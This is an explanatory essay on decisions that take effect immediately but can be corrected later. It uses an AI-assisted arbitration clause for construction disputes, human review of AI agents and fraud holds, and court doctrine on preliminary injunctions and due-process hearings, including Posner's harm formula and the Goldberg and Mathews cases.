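# AI decisions that take effect at once and can be corrected later

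## What does it mean for an AI decision to bind provisionally?

A provisional decision takes effect or binds people immediately, but a fuller review can still replace it. Human institutions made such decisions long before software did. A court can freeze a bank account before a trial, and a construction contract can require an owner to pay a builder first and dispute the bill later. Automated systems now make provisional decisions too, as when a fraud detector blocks a card payment or a lender's model turns down a loan before any employee has looked at the case.

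Such an arrangement has two tiers. The first tier is the fast decision-maker, now often an AI system. The correction tier is the slower person, body or process with the power to reverse its decisions. People who defend letting an AI system decide first usually argue that a mistake does less harm when the correction tier can put it right. This is sometimes true, depending on several separate facts about the people affected, the reviewer and the harm, which are easy to overlook when a decision is simply called "correctable".

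### Advice, drafts and final decisions

The losing party must comply with a provisional decision even while contesting it, whereas the recipient of advice may ignore it. For example, the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) of the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers disputes outside the courts, let both sides agree at the outset that an award will be advisory, in which case the loser may disregard it.

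A draft has no effect until someone approves it. Pre-approval is review that must finish before a decision takes effect, so a mistake the reviewer catches does little harm beyond the delay. People can also review the work of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, either before or after the agents act. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build such programs, describes both patterns. In one, the agent pauses for permission before each consequential action. In the other, it acts and then shows a person the result "before committing or continuing". Acting first does not always make a decision provisional. An agent's edits to a private copy of some code are still a draft, whereas an email to a customer takes effect once the agent sends it.

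Whether an AI decision is provisional depends on the institution around the model, so it can't be determined from the model alone. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, classes spam filters, automated lending decisions and fraud detectors as "human-on-the-loop" only as long as people can override them afterwards. If people can't, the same software counts as "human-out-of-the-loop", even though its decisions may look identical from the outside.

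Lawyers use the term "interim finality" when a decision binds now but can be reviewed later. In *PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero) TBK v CRW Joint Operation (Indonesia)*, a Singapore High Court judgment about a gas pipeline, Coomaraswamy (2014) summarised the idea as "pay now, argue later" and set out what it requires in disputes over payment to contractors. A neutral body must be able to give a binding interim ruling quickly and fairly cheaply. The winner needs an equally quick way to make the loser comply. The ruling must also leave both sides free to reach a final answer on the merits later.

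### One decision from start to finish

URCA's *AI-Assisted AAA Initial Decision Maker Provision*, a sample clause from the Utah Roofing Contractors Association, contains most of the elements of a provisionally binding AI decision in a few lines. An initial decision-maker rules on claims while a building project is still running. Under the American Institute of Architects' standard contract, this is usually the project's architect, and the parties must seek an initial decision before they go to mediation (AIA Contract Documents, 2023). The sample clause gives the job to the AAA's AI Arbitrator. Software drafts the award, and a human arbitrator revises and signs it, so nobody under the clause has to obey a ruling that no person has reviewed.

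Suppose a roofer finds rotten decking under an old roof, replaces it, and bills the owner an extra $40,000. The owner replies that the original price covered the work. Both submit statements and documents, and the first tier decides in the roofer's favor.

The decision then binds both sides "on an interim basis" until a settlement, an arbitration or a court case modifies it, and both must carry on with the job. It is less clear whether the owner must also pay the $40,000, because the clause requires the owner to pay "undisputed amounts" and the owner disputes this one. The Red Book, the international standard form used in the Singapore case, is clearer. It requires both parties to "promptly give effect" to a dispute board's decision unless and until a settlement or an award revises it.

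Even wording that strong does not guarantee that a party will obey. In November 2008 the pipeline's dispute board found that the contractor was entitled to about US$17.3 million. The employer, an Indonesian state-owned gas company, accepted that it owed prompt payment from that day and that withholding the money breached the contract. It had still not paid when Coomaraswamy ruled in July 2014, after two arbitrations and earlier appeals over how the contractor could enforce the decision. According to the law firm Fenwick Elliott, a majority of the Court of Appeal upheld the order to pay in 2015.

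In the roof example, the challenge window opens when the owner receives notice of the decision. During this window, which lasts fourteen days from receipt under the sample clause, either party can contest the provisional decision. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, an award counts as delivered on the day the online platform notifies the parties, so the fourteen days could start before anyone has opened the message. A written objection keeps the dispute open but does not suspend the decision. If neither side objects, the decision becomes final.

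Other contracts are more lenient about silence. The Red Book allows 28 days to object. Under the 2007 edition of the architects' contract, which appears in the papers of the City of Paris, Texas, silence alone doesn't forfeit any rights. The right to take the dispute further lapses only if one party demands, within 30 days, that the other file for mediation, and the other then fails to file in time. The sample clause doesn't require a warning like this, so it treats an owner who was away the same as one who agrees with the decision.

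If the owner objects in time, the claim moves to the contract's ordinary procedures. A mediator can help the parties settle but cannot overrule anyone, so only the arbitrator or court at the final stage can correct the decision. The AAA's rules for its AI process do not provide for such a correction. Once the human arbitrator has signed the award, they may fix clerical, typographical and calculation errors but may not revisit the claims. The rules also provide only for binding awards and purely advisory ones, so the decision's interim force comes from the clause alone. Anyone who adopts the clause would do well to spell out how it fits with the AAA's rules.

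The arbitrator or court then confirms or reverses the decision, ideally after a fresh look. The risk is lock-in, where the early decision influences the later one that was meant to reconsider it. Contracts can increase or reduce this risk. The Red Book makes the dispute board's decision admissible as evidence in the later arbitration, while the AAA's rules forbid parties to cite an advisory award in any later proceeding.

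Last, someone has to compensate for the losses. If the owner has paid and then wins, the roofer returns $40,000. This refund is a compensating action, which makes up for an earlier action without restoring the exact prior state. The owner may have borrowed the money at interest, or put off other repairs for a year. Harm that remains after the reversal is called residual harm. It usually grows with latency, which is the time, or the number of further decisions, between an error and its correction.

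### Four claims inside "correctable"

The roofing decision is correctable only if someone can notice the error, someone will contest it, the reviewer will recognise it, and reversal will undo the harm. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other three hold.

The owner can notice a mistake fairly easily, because they signed the contract and know what the price was supposed to cover. This is harder for a person refused a loan by a bank's model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, and common explanation tools provide little such information. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show why in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. An applicant might learn that asking for a larger loan would have raised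 her chances. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong about some cases similar to hers, but it does not show that her own refusal was wrong. Three other kinds of evidence would support a reversal: equally well-supported models disagree about her, the lender has false information about her, or the lender left out a fact that would have changed the decision. She can sometimes find the last two herself, but only someone with access to the lender's data and modelling choices is likely to find the first.

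Whether people contest an error they have noticed depends on their money, time and nerve. Even the AAA's streamlined AI process costs a claimant $2,500 to enter. An owner who has lost $1,500 probably will not pay for a fuller hearing, however obvious the mistake, though one who has lost $40,000 may well do so.

The third claim, that the reviewer will recognise the error, depends on what the reviewer can see. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. Let *y* be the fact that the decision-maker cares about, with *y* = 1 if an applicant would repay a loan. A decision is normatively correct if it matches *y*. Nobody can observe *y* in advance, so the lender approves the loan when the probability of repayment given the applicant's features *x*, P(*Y* = 1 | *x*), is above a threshold *τ*. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows this rule using the true probability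 and true features. It can still be normatively wrong, as when an applicant would repay but has features that put the probability below *τ*.

The roofing dispute has the same structure. An award may be wrong because the documents in the file were misread, or because the email that settles the matter is missing. A reviewer who works from the same file can find the first error but not the second. Under the AAA's rules, the software and the human arbitrator both consider only what the parties submitted. Arbitrators under the Red Book may hear evidence and arguments that the dispute board never had. People use "review" for both a second look at an old file and a hearing with new evidence, though they are different safeguards.

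The fourth claim is about what happens after a decision is reversed. The roofer can return the money if still solvent. If the dispute had been about which membrane to lay, the roof would have been finished long before an arbitrator ruled, and the parties could only argue over compensation.

The first three claims together determine the correction probability, which is the chance that a wrong decision is found, through a challenge or otherwise, and then reversed. Institutions more often publish the challenge rate, which is the share of decisions that someone contests, and the reversal rate, which is the share of contested decisions that the correction tier changes in whole or in part. Neither rate gives the correction probability, because neither counts the errors that nobody raised. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. People contest 20 of the 1,000, and the reviewer reverses 10, all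 of them real errors. The challenge rate is 2 per cent and the reversal rate is 50 per cent, which makes the reviewer look vigilant. But the correction probability is only 10 per cent, because 90 of the 100 wrong decisions still stand.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test for AI-backed decisions, which is whether an affected person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. This is a good test of whether people have a way to challenge decisions, but it does not measure how many use it, so a system could pass with those 90 errors still uncorrected.

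### If no human signed the decision

Under the sample clause, the human arbitrator currently reviews the software's draft before it binds anyone, and an arbitrator or court may review the result afterwards. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for "detecting and correcting any deficiencies" before the award is issued. Without this first review, every error the arbitrator would have caught would take effect, and the owner would have fourteen days to spot it.

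The grounds for challenging an award would change too. Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, two lawyers writing in Law360 (2025), expect that challenges to awards from the AI process will often turn on whether the human exercised independent judgment. Without a human, a challenger would have to attack the software's reasoning or the parties' consent to use it. The rules on bias would also need replacing, since they rely on an arbitrator who must disclose conflicts of interest and whom a party can have removed.

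Removing the arbitrator would save the parties only about a week in a process that can take nine weeks or more. The AAA's rules give the respondent 10 business days to answer, then allow 30 more for three rounds of submissions. The award is due within five business days after the parties have commented on the software's summaries. Removing the arbitrator would do more to lower fees and to let the AAA take on more cases at once. The AAA itself doubts that anyone wants this. In a remark quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it predicted that nobody would trust an AI arbitrator that returned an answer two seconds after someone pressed a button.

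### Why speed and volume favour deciding first

Delays in resolving construction disputes mostly hurt the contractor. Coomaraswamy observed that contractors do the work before they are paid, so a long dispute leaves them short of cash and lets the employer force a low settlement. URCA gives a similar reason for its clause, which is that disputes need a prompt interim decision before they damage the schedule or increase the cost of the claim. These arguments are about delay, so they apply whether a person or an AI decides.

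AI changes the volume of decisions. Pre-approval takes a reviewer's time on every decision, while a provisional arrangement takes it only on the contested ones. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day. At five minutes each, pre-approval takes about 833 hours a day, or more than a hundred full-time reviewers. If people contest 2 per cent of the decisions and each challenge gets half an hour of careful review, the reviews take 100 hours a day, or about a dozen full-time reviewers.

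AI agents make the problem worse because one task can involve a long series of small actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and governments, notes that agents differ from earlier generative models because they act directly on their surroundings, and that releases accelerated sharply in 2025. A person who must approve each step tends to stop reading. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which ranks agents by the role left to the user, lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for designs in which the user only approves. Approving the overall plan instead is quicker, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the person then cannot catch a wrong detail in a single command. The alternative to review afterwards is therefore often a person approving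 actions without reading them, which makes review afterwards look better than it would against a careful human check.

All of the saving in the example comes from the 9,800 decisions a day that nobody reviews. That is a good trade-off if people stay silent because the decisions are right. If they stay silent because they never noticed the decisions or lacked the means to object, the dozen reviewers will still have a manageable workload, but the errors will go uncorrected.

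## When do courts issue orders before deciding who is right?

A preliminary injunction is a court order that makes a party do something, or more often stop doing something, until the court decides the case. A temporary restraining order does the same for a shorter time. A US federal judge can issue one at an hour's notice, on thin evidence and sometimes without hearing the other side, and it expires after fourteen days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side and can last until judgment. Disobeying either order is contempt of court, which judges can punish.

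Both orders bind a defendant before any court has found that they did anything wrong. Judges accept this because the defendant might otherwise demolish a disputed house or send a disputed painting abroad before the trial. The early order is a provisional decision that the trial can correct, although the same judge often presides over both.

### The American and English tests

The leading American case is about whales. The US Navy trained its crews to find submarines with sonar off southern California, and environmental groups sued, arguing that the sound injured marine mammals and that the Navy should first have prepared a full environmental impact statement. A district judge ordered the Navy, among other things, to switch off the sonar whenever anyone spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards of a ship. Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, wrote for the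 Supreme Court majority that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must establish four things:

- the plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits, which means winning the case itself;
- the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of equities, roughly the hardship to each side, tips in the plaintiff's favour;
- the order is in the public interest.

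The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Roberts thought this standard was too lenient for an "extraordinary remedy". Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, preferred a sliding scale, under which a very strong case can make up for less certain harm.

The majority then struck down the disputed restrictions without deciding whether the plaintiffs were likely to win. At worst, the plaintiffs faced harm to an unknown number of the animals they studied and watched, while the Navy might have to send badly trained crews against enemy submarines. The appeals court had relied on the order being correctable, saying the Navy could return for emergency relief if the order actually left it unable to train. Roberts called this "cold comfort", because the Navy could seek that relief only after it had suffered the damage.

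English judges start with a lower bar, requiring the claimant to show only that there is a serious issue to be tried. They follow Lord Diplock's speech in *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), which Newey (2025) quotes at length in *Yodel Delivery Network Limited v Jacob Corlett & Ors*. The judge then asks whether money paid after the trial would adequately compensate the claimant, and whether the defendant could afford it. If so, the judge should normally refuse the injunction, "however strong the plaintiff's claim appeared". If not, the judge asks whether money would adequately compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong, and whether the claimant could afford it.

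When the answers leave doubt, the judge weighs the "balance of convenience", and if that is even, it is prudent to preserve the status quo. According to Hill (2025), in *Commercial Injunction*, a barrister's digest of recent rulings, the strength of each side's case usually matters only if the risks of irremediable harm are similar. Lord Hoffmann stated the underlying principle in *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v Olint Corp Ltd (Jamaica)* (2009), which is that the judge should choose the course likely to cause "the least irremediable prejudice", so that the trial can best repair any mistake.

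A dispute over Yodel, a British parcel company, illustrates these steps. Two companies linked to a former owner said they had rights to buy enough shares to control Yodel. They asked the court to stop its new owner from reorganising the business until a trial had settled who was entitled to the shares. In June 2025 the judge agreed that the claim raised a serious issue but refused the order. Yodel would still exist after the reorganisation, in a different form, so damages could compensate the claimants for the delay. The claimants could not credibly promise to cover any losses the order caused Yodel. Yodel had lost more than £48 million in 2023, and an order would have delayed the plan meant to rescue it. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal that summer. Fancourt gave judgment in December, about six months after the first refusal (*Yodel -v- Corlett (judgment and summary)*, 2025).

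### The arithmetic of a wrong order

The law professor John Leubsdorf argued in 1978 that a judge should try to minimise the irreparable harm that an early mistake would cause. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned the idea into a formula. The judge should grant the injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, so 1 − P is the probability that the defendant will. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Harm that the final judgment can remedy doesn't count. Harm to outsiders counts toward Hp or Hd, depending on which decision would cause it.

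Suppose the plaintiff has a 40 per cent chance of winning and would lose 100 without an order, while the defendant would lose 50 under one. The expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40 if the judge refuses the order and 0.6 × 50 = 30 if the judge grants it. The judge should therefore grant the order, even though the plaintiff will probably lose the case.

If "likely" means more than 50 per cent, a judge who requires likely success would refuse the order, even though refusing it leads to greater expected harm. Under the formula, the judge should grant the order if P is greater than Hd ÷ (Hp + Hd), which here is 50 ÷ 150, or one third. The threshold is one half only if both sides have the same amount to lose. When the plaintiff has more to lose, a fixed requirement of likely success blocks orders that would reduce expected harm. When the defendant has more to lose, the requirement adds little, since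 the balance of hardships already counts against the order.

The stricter rule still has some merit. An injunction uses the court's power against someone who may be innocent, and the formula gives no extra weight to that. The judge's estimate of P is also a guess from an incomplete record. If the true figure were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the expected harm would be 30 from refusing and 35 from granting, so the judge should refuse. But a judge who granted the order would have added only 5 to the expected harm. Small errors in P matter little near the threshold, and the large losses come from misjudging P badly or overlooking a serious harm.

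Posner didn't offer the formula as a new legal standard, and admitted that judges usually can't put numbers on the factors. Another scholar, Douglas Laycock, objected that there may be no single correct number even in theory, because each symbol stands for a range of possible events with different probabilities. He thought judges should use rougher categories, such as a strong or weak case and harm that they can or cannot fix later. His objection to exact numbers is fair, but a judge using those categories still has to compare the same four factors.

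### Making someone pay for the mistake

Courts can also reduce the harm of a wrong order by arranging in advance for the party who asked for it to pay for the losses. In US federal courts, a plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction must post security, called an injunction bond, which the defendant can claim against after winning the case. In England, the claimant gives an undertaking in damages, a promise to the court to pay for losses the order causes if it turns out to have been wrong.

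In Posner's case, a manufacturer of surgical staplers had ended its contract with its American distributor, which was left with between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold stock. The distributor's loss was irreparable partly because it was hard to measure, but mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and probably couldn't have paid damages. The distributor was rich and posted a $5 million bond, so the manufacturer was much better protected if the court wrongly granted the order than the distributor was if the court wrongly refused it.

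In the worked example, a bond that reliably covered 30 of the defendant's loss of 50 would cut Hd to 20, and the expected cost of granting would fall from 30 to 12. Defendants can also post bonds. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) describes "no-injunction bonds", which cover the plaintiff's losses if the judge refuses the order. If the bond covers all of those losses, Hp falls to zero and the plaintiff no longer needs an injunction.

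These promises have weaknesses. The bond in the stapler case capped what the manufacturer could recover, and the manufacturer would have had to prove its losses. The money might have arrived after the company had gone out of business. Bray notes that American courts often don't enforce the requirement to post security. English courts can demand security for a doubtful undertaking, but the party asking for it needs credible evidence of the likely loss and can recover only losses that the order itself caused.

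A strict rule would also favour the rich. Lord Denning said in 1980 that a court shouldn't refuse to freeze a defendant's assets just because the plaintiff is poor, and English courts now normally excuse people on legal aid from the undertaking. A wronged defendant then bears the loss. Even a solvent party who pays in full cannot always undo the damage. Brooks, who criticised the usual tests in 2023, draws on work by Ofer Grosskopf and Barak Medina to point out that compensation often only changes who bears a loss. Paying the owner of a wrongly demolished house its full price does not restore the house.

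### Bray's three functions

Bray, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, describes three functions of an early order. It can preserve options the court may want at the end of the case. It can preview the judge's decision, which may lead the parties to settle. It can also accelerate the decision by giving one side now what it would otherwise receive after trial. Judges use the same test for all three functions, although each requires a different skill.

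An early order can preserve a remedy that would otherwise be lost. In a trade secret dispute, for example, once the defendant has published the secret, no judgment can make it secret again. A judge deciding whether to forbid publication in the meantime has to consider how much keeping the secret is worth and how likely the court is to need that remedy. This means predicting both who will win and what the winner would get, since a plaintiff who will win only money doesn't need an order protecting the secret. The judge weighs this against the irreparable harm the order would do to the defendant, the court and outsiders.

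Bray adds a third consideration, learning. The judge can change the order as evidence comes in, so it shouldn't stay in place until the trial without review. Bray recommends orders that expire, and milestones that prompt the judge to reconsider them. In a challenge to a new regulation, for example, the judge could block the rule only for the plaintiff and compare what happens to the plaintiff with what happens to everyone else. Courts often assess the matter only once instead.

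Bray thinks judges who are preserving options should pay less attention to the merits, because judges are bad at predicting who will win. Judge Mosman's concurring opinion in a 2011 logging case provides an example. Both sides agreed that loggers would cut more than 1,600 acres if the court did nothing, but their legal arguments were still undeveloped. Bray would therefore use the merits mainly to screen out cases that raise no serious question. A judge who publicly announced a firmer view might also find it harder to abandon later.

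Posner's formula helps to explain when Bray is right. If waiting would do 5 units of harm to the defendant and going ahead would do 100 to the plaintiff, the threshold for P, the plaintiff's chance of winning, is 5 ÷ 105, or just under 5 per cent. The formula favours the order whether that chance is 20 per cent or 70 per cent, so a rough estimate is enough. If each side would suffer 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50 per cent and the decision depends entirely on P. An order that preserves options therefore depends little on the merits when waiting does little harm, which is common but not universal.

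Using an injunction ruling to preview the final decision depends heavily on the merits. Parties settle more easily when they agree on what a case is worth, and the ruling shows them what the judge thinks. If the judge is wrong, they settle on the wrong terms. Judges can give hints in a settlement conference instead, but a private remark commits them less than a published ruling with reasons. It's also unclear how often injunctions lead to settlements. Bray cites researchers who found fewer settlements than expected, and a theoretical model in which refusing an injunction encourages settlement while granting one discourages it.

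Acceleration by injunction also requires accurate prediction, and Bray thinks injunctions aren't needed for it. A judge can combine the injunction hearing with the trial, or treat the request as a motion for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. The parties can also agree to an early trial. These options bring the final decision forward without requiring the judge to predict it.

Some early predictions are nonetheless reliable. Bray contrasts a dispute over an ordinary non-compete clause, where precedent may settle the question and most judges would agree, with a challenge to a new federal regulation. In the second case, the law may be new, nobody has yet seen the rule's effects, and plaintiffs can often pick a sympathetic judge. This distinction is probably more useful for AI than any general claim about how accurate early decisions are. A system that applies a clear rule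 to complete records is much better placed to speed up a decision than one that has to interpret a vague standard.

### Brooks's objection to balancing

Brooks thinks judges shouldn't weigh the equities or the public interest unless the law would let them do so after a full trial. In *Comanche Nation v. United States*, the Comanche Nation wanted to stop another tribe from opening a casino, and the main legal question was the meaning of a treaty and some federal regulations. The judge wrote that the merits deserved more thought later, but temporarily blocked the casino after weighing the other tribe's lost income against the risk of crime and the Comanches' loss of authority over the land. No judge could have decided the final case by weighing those harms. Brooks argues that while the order lasted, whether the casino could open depended on the judge's view of good policy rather than on the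 treaty.

An early decision differs from one made after a full trial because the judge will get another chance to decide. The judge should therefore consider the merits together with option value, the room each choice leaves for changing course. The usual defence of looking beyond the merits is that the law is still uncertain at the early stage, but Brooks replies that judges are often uncertain after a full trial too, and they still follow their best guess.

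Brooks gives this a formula of the same shape as Posner's. The judge should choose option A over option B if

p × ΩB > (1 − p) × ΩA

Here p is the probability that the court will finally choose A. ΩA is the share of A's effects that nobody could reverse by the time of the final decision, and ΩB is the same share for B. Suppose a prisoner with a 40 per cent chance of eventually winning asks for a stay of execution. Brooks supposes that a year's stay would make 5 per cent of its effects permanent, such as the cost of another year in prison. An execution would make all of its effects permanent at once. The figure for denying the stay is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the figure for granting it is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the judge should grant it.

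If both choices become irreversible at the same rate, the two Ωs cancel and the judge should pick the side more likely to win. This includes cases where everything becomes final at once, such as a request to hold a protest next week. Brooks would therefore refuse the order in the earlier example, where P is 0.4 and the Ωs are equal, even though the plaintiff stands to lose twice as much. On this view, the legislature has already decided which losses matter, and a judge who counts them again is second-guessing it.

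The argument is strongest where the law has settled how to weigh the harms. It also depends on treating a wrong order and a wrong refusal as equally serious departures from the law, which not everyone will accept. And Brooks still has to weigh some of the harms. To arrive at 5 per cent for the stay, Brooks had to decide how much the execution matters compared with the prison costs, and admits that this takes a value judgment. Bray and Brooks both want early orders to protect the final decision, but Bray would play down the merits and keep the hardships, while Brooks would do the reverse.

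### What carries over to AI decisions

English courts have traditionally been more cautious about orders that force someone to act than about orders that forbid a change, because a forced act usually carries more risk of injustice. Courts give more weight to an order's effect than to its label. In *Nordic Power Partners v Rio Alto*, a 2025 case that Hill reports, the order required one side to help move disputed money into escrow, an account that neither side controlled, but the judge treated it as closer to an order keeping things as they were.

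The same distinction applies to software. If a bank's AI system holds a suspicious transfer for a day, a reviewer can still send the money either way. If the system pays the money to one of two claimants, the reviewer may be unable to recover it. A modest suspicion can therefore justify a hold if the delay does little harm, but a payment requires accuracy closer to that of a final decision.

Keeping things as they are can also do harm, and it often favours one side, as when an owner withholds a contractor's payment. Lord Diplock argued that stopping someone from starting something new only postpones it, whereas interrupting an established business forces it to start again. An online marketplace therefore does less harm by delaying a new seller's first listing than by suspending a shop with years of trade, even if its software labels both accounts "pending review".

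Under Posner's rule, a risk score is also not enough to decide whether to hold a payment. A fraud model may estimate P, the chance that the payment is fraudulent, but the right cut-off depends on the harms as well. Suppose a customer would permanently lose $5,000 if a fraudulent payment went through, and a day's delay to a genuine one would cost $50. The bank should hold the payment if the chance of fraud is above 50 ÷ 5,050, or about 1 per cent. If the delay would cost the customer $5,000, perhaps because the sale of a house would fall through, the cut-off rises to 50 per cent. A bank that uses a single cut-off for every payment ignores this difference. An AI system that handles thousands of similar payments does have one advantage over a judge, because it can often check its estimates against what happened later, though not for harms that customers never report.

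Brooks's objection applies to some systems better than others. If a statute says who qualifies for a benefit, software that withheld payments on the ground that the public interest outweighed the claimant's hardship would be replacing the statute. But when a marketplace suspends a seller under its own terms of service, no legislature has already weighed the seller's losses, so there's a better case for weighing them now.

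A bank could easily copy undertakings by promising in advance to compensate customers for wrongful holds. A company can now often gain from a cautious system while its customers are harmed by the system's mistakes, and a duty to pay would give the company a reason to count those mistakes.

The largest difference is that a court issues an early order inside a lawsuit that is already heading for a final decision, unless the parties settle or give up. Many automated decisions are reviewed only if somebody asks, so the formula for AI must also include the probability of correction. Bray's expiring orders suggest a partial solution, in which a hold could lapse after a few days unless a person reviewed the case and renewed it. The institution would then have to act to keep its decision in force, whereas under the roofing clause a decision becomes final if nobody challenges it. A customer who never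 noticed the hold would still get the money back.

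## When may a decision take effect before the affected party is fully heard?

A judge issues an injunction in a lawsuit that is already under way, but a government agency may stop someone's benefits without a lawsuit or a judge, and the person may get a hearing only by asking for one. The U.S. Constitution's Due Process Clauses forbid federal and state governments to take a person's liberty or property without a fair procedure, and the Supreme Court treats benefits granted by statute as a kind of property. The government must therefore hear the person at some point, but not always before the payments stop. In 1970 the Court required a hearing before welfare payments are stopped, but in 1976 it declined to require one beforehand for disability insurance.

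### Welfare and disability benefits

The welfare case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents brought it after officials stopped their aid or threatened to. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified had to discuss it with them before recommending that aid end. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient received a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official also agreed, aid stopped at once. The recipient could then ask for a full hearing before an independent state officer, and received the withheld aid if they won.

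New York already had a way to correct wrong decisions later and repay people. The Court still held that the city had to hear recipients before cutting off their benefits. This early hearing could be informal, and a complete record could wait. But recipients had to be able to speak to the decision-maker, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer if they could find one. The decision-maker had to be impartial and give reasons.

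*Mathews v. Eldridge* concerned Social Security disability insurance, which pays people whose medical condition prevents them from working. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the majority opinion. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had tentatively found that his disability had ended. He wrote back that the agency already had enough evidence to show he was still disabled. His benefits stopped after July.

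Eldridge could have asked the agency to reconsider, then had a hearing before an administrative law judge, and finally gone to court, with back pay if he won at any stage. Instead he relied on *Goldberg* and sued to get a hearing before his benefits were cut off. He won in two lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court.

### The three factors

The majority in *Mathews* set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

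- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the extra safeguard would cost.

The Court had not yet written this list in 1970, but its reasons in *Goldberg* fit it well.

In both cases, anyone who won later would get back pay, so the private interest was income during the wait. For people on welfare, that income paid for food, housing and medical care, so a wrong cut-off could remove "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court added that people struggling to find their next meal are badly placed to fight a bureaucracy. A wrong cut-off could therefore also make them less likely to get the decision corrected.

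Disability insurance does not depend on financial need, so the U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned that a recipient might have savings, a spouse's wages or other public aid. It conceded that this difference from need-based aid could be overstated. Someone disabled enough to qualify could hardly take a temporary job, and would wait more than a year after the cut-off for a decision based on a hearing. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that creditors had reportedly foreclosed on Eldridge's home and repossessed the furniture, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

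The risk of error depended largely on the kind of evidence. Welfare disputes were often about whether someone was telling the truth. The city had stopped paying benefits to Juan DeJesus, one of the plaintiffs in *Goldberg*, for refusing treatment for drug addiction, and he maintained that he did not use drugs. The Court thought written statements were a poor way to settle such questions because most recipients could not write effectively or pay for help, and a person writing a letter cannot see which points trouble the official who will read it.

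Disability decisions relied mostly on doctors' reports, X-rays and laboratory tests, which are at least as useful in a written file as at an oral hearing. The agency also told recipients its tentative reasons and gave their representatives access to the file before it decided. The majority concluded that an oral hearing would prevent relatively few additional mistakes. The trial judge had disagreed, because deciding whether someone can work may require subjective judgments about conflicting evidence. The majority accepted that credibility might matter in some cases, but it designed the rule for "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". This is a reasonable way to choose a procedure for millions of people, though it doesn't help someone whose case is an exception.

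The government's interest was mainly in saving money. In *Goldberg* the Court accepted that ineligible people would probably never repay what they received while waiting for a hearing, and told officials to limit the cost by holding hearings sooner. Justice Black objected that the government would have to keep paying money that it "does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe". In *Mathews* the majority gave this cost more weight. It expected most people to demand a hearing if their benefits continued until they got one, and noted that the money might be taken from people who deserved help. Black had also warned that weighing interests would not show how the next case would come out, and six years later the Court weighed similar interests in *Mathews* and reached the opposite result.

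### What the reversal rates showed

Eldridge's supporters argued that the agency's procedure was unreliable, since people who appealed after reconsideration won 58.6 per cent of the time. The majority replied that this figure left out everyone who had not appealed that far. Reversals came to 12.2 per cent of all denials of benefits, and about three-quarters of them happened at reconsideration, where the median wait was two months. Excluding those reversals, the rate was 3.3 per cent.

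The majority did not treat any of these figures as decisive. Recipients could submit new evidence at every stage of the agency's process, and 30 to 40 per cent of appealed cases involved a new medical examination, so a reversal might reflect information the first official never had.

This is a good reason not to blame the first official, but a weaker reason to let the cut-off happen first. If a new examination shows that someone was disabled all along, the agency still took a year's income from a person who was entitled to it. The 12.2 per cent figure also excludes errors that nobody appealed, and some people who gave up may have been eligible but too ill or discouraged to continue.

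The balance depends heavily on the true error rate. Suppose 12.2 per cent of terminations are wrong, and everyone keeps their benefits until a hearing. For every 1,000 people, the agency protects 122 who are eligible and pays 878 who are not, or about seven ineligible people for each eligible one. If half are wrong, the ratio is one to one, and the case for hearing people first is much stronger. The Court could not tell from any of the rates before it which situation was closer to the truth.

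### Emergencies and their limits

Officials can sometimes act before giving the affected person any hearing. In *Goldberg* the U.S. Supreme Court listed several examples, including Chicago's seizure of food unfit to eat, in a 1908 case, and a federal seizure of mislabelled vitamins, in a 1950 case. It quoted an appeals court, which said officials may act first when the public faces harm and the private interest is reasonably thought less important. If officials must hold a hearing before they seize bad food, people may eat it in the meantime. If the food turns out to be safe, its owner has lost goods with a market price, and that loss is easier to repay than a family's missed meals.

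Courts later considered how far this reasoning extends when there is no emergency. In 1988 John DiGiovanni, who was suing Brian Doehr over an alleged assault, asked a Connecticut judge to attach Doehr's home for $75,000. An attachment gives a claimant a hold on property so that it will be available to pay a judgment. DiGiovanni's supporting statement had five one-sentence paragraphs. The judge granted the request, and Doehr heard about it only after the sheriff had attached the house.

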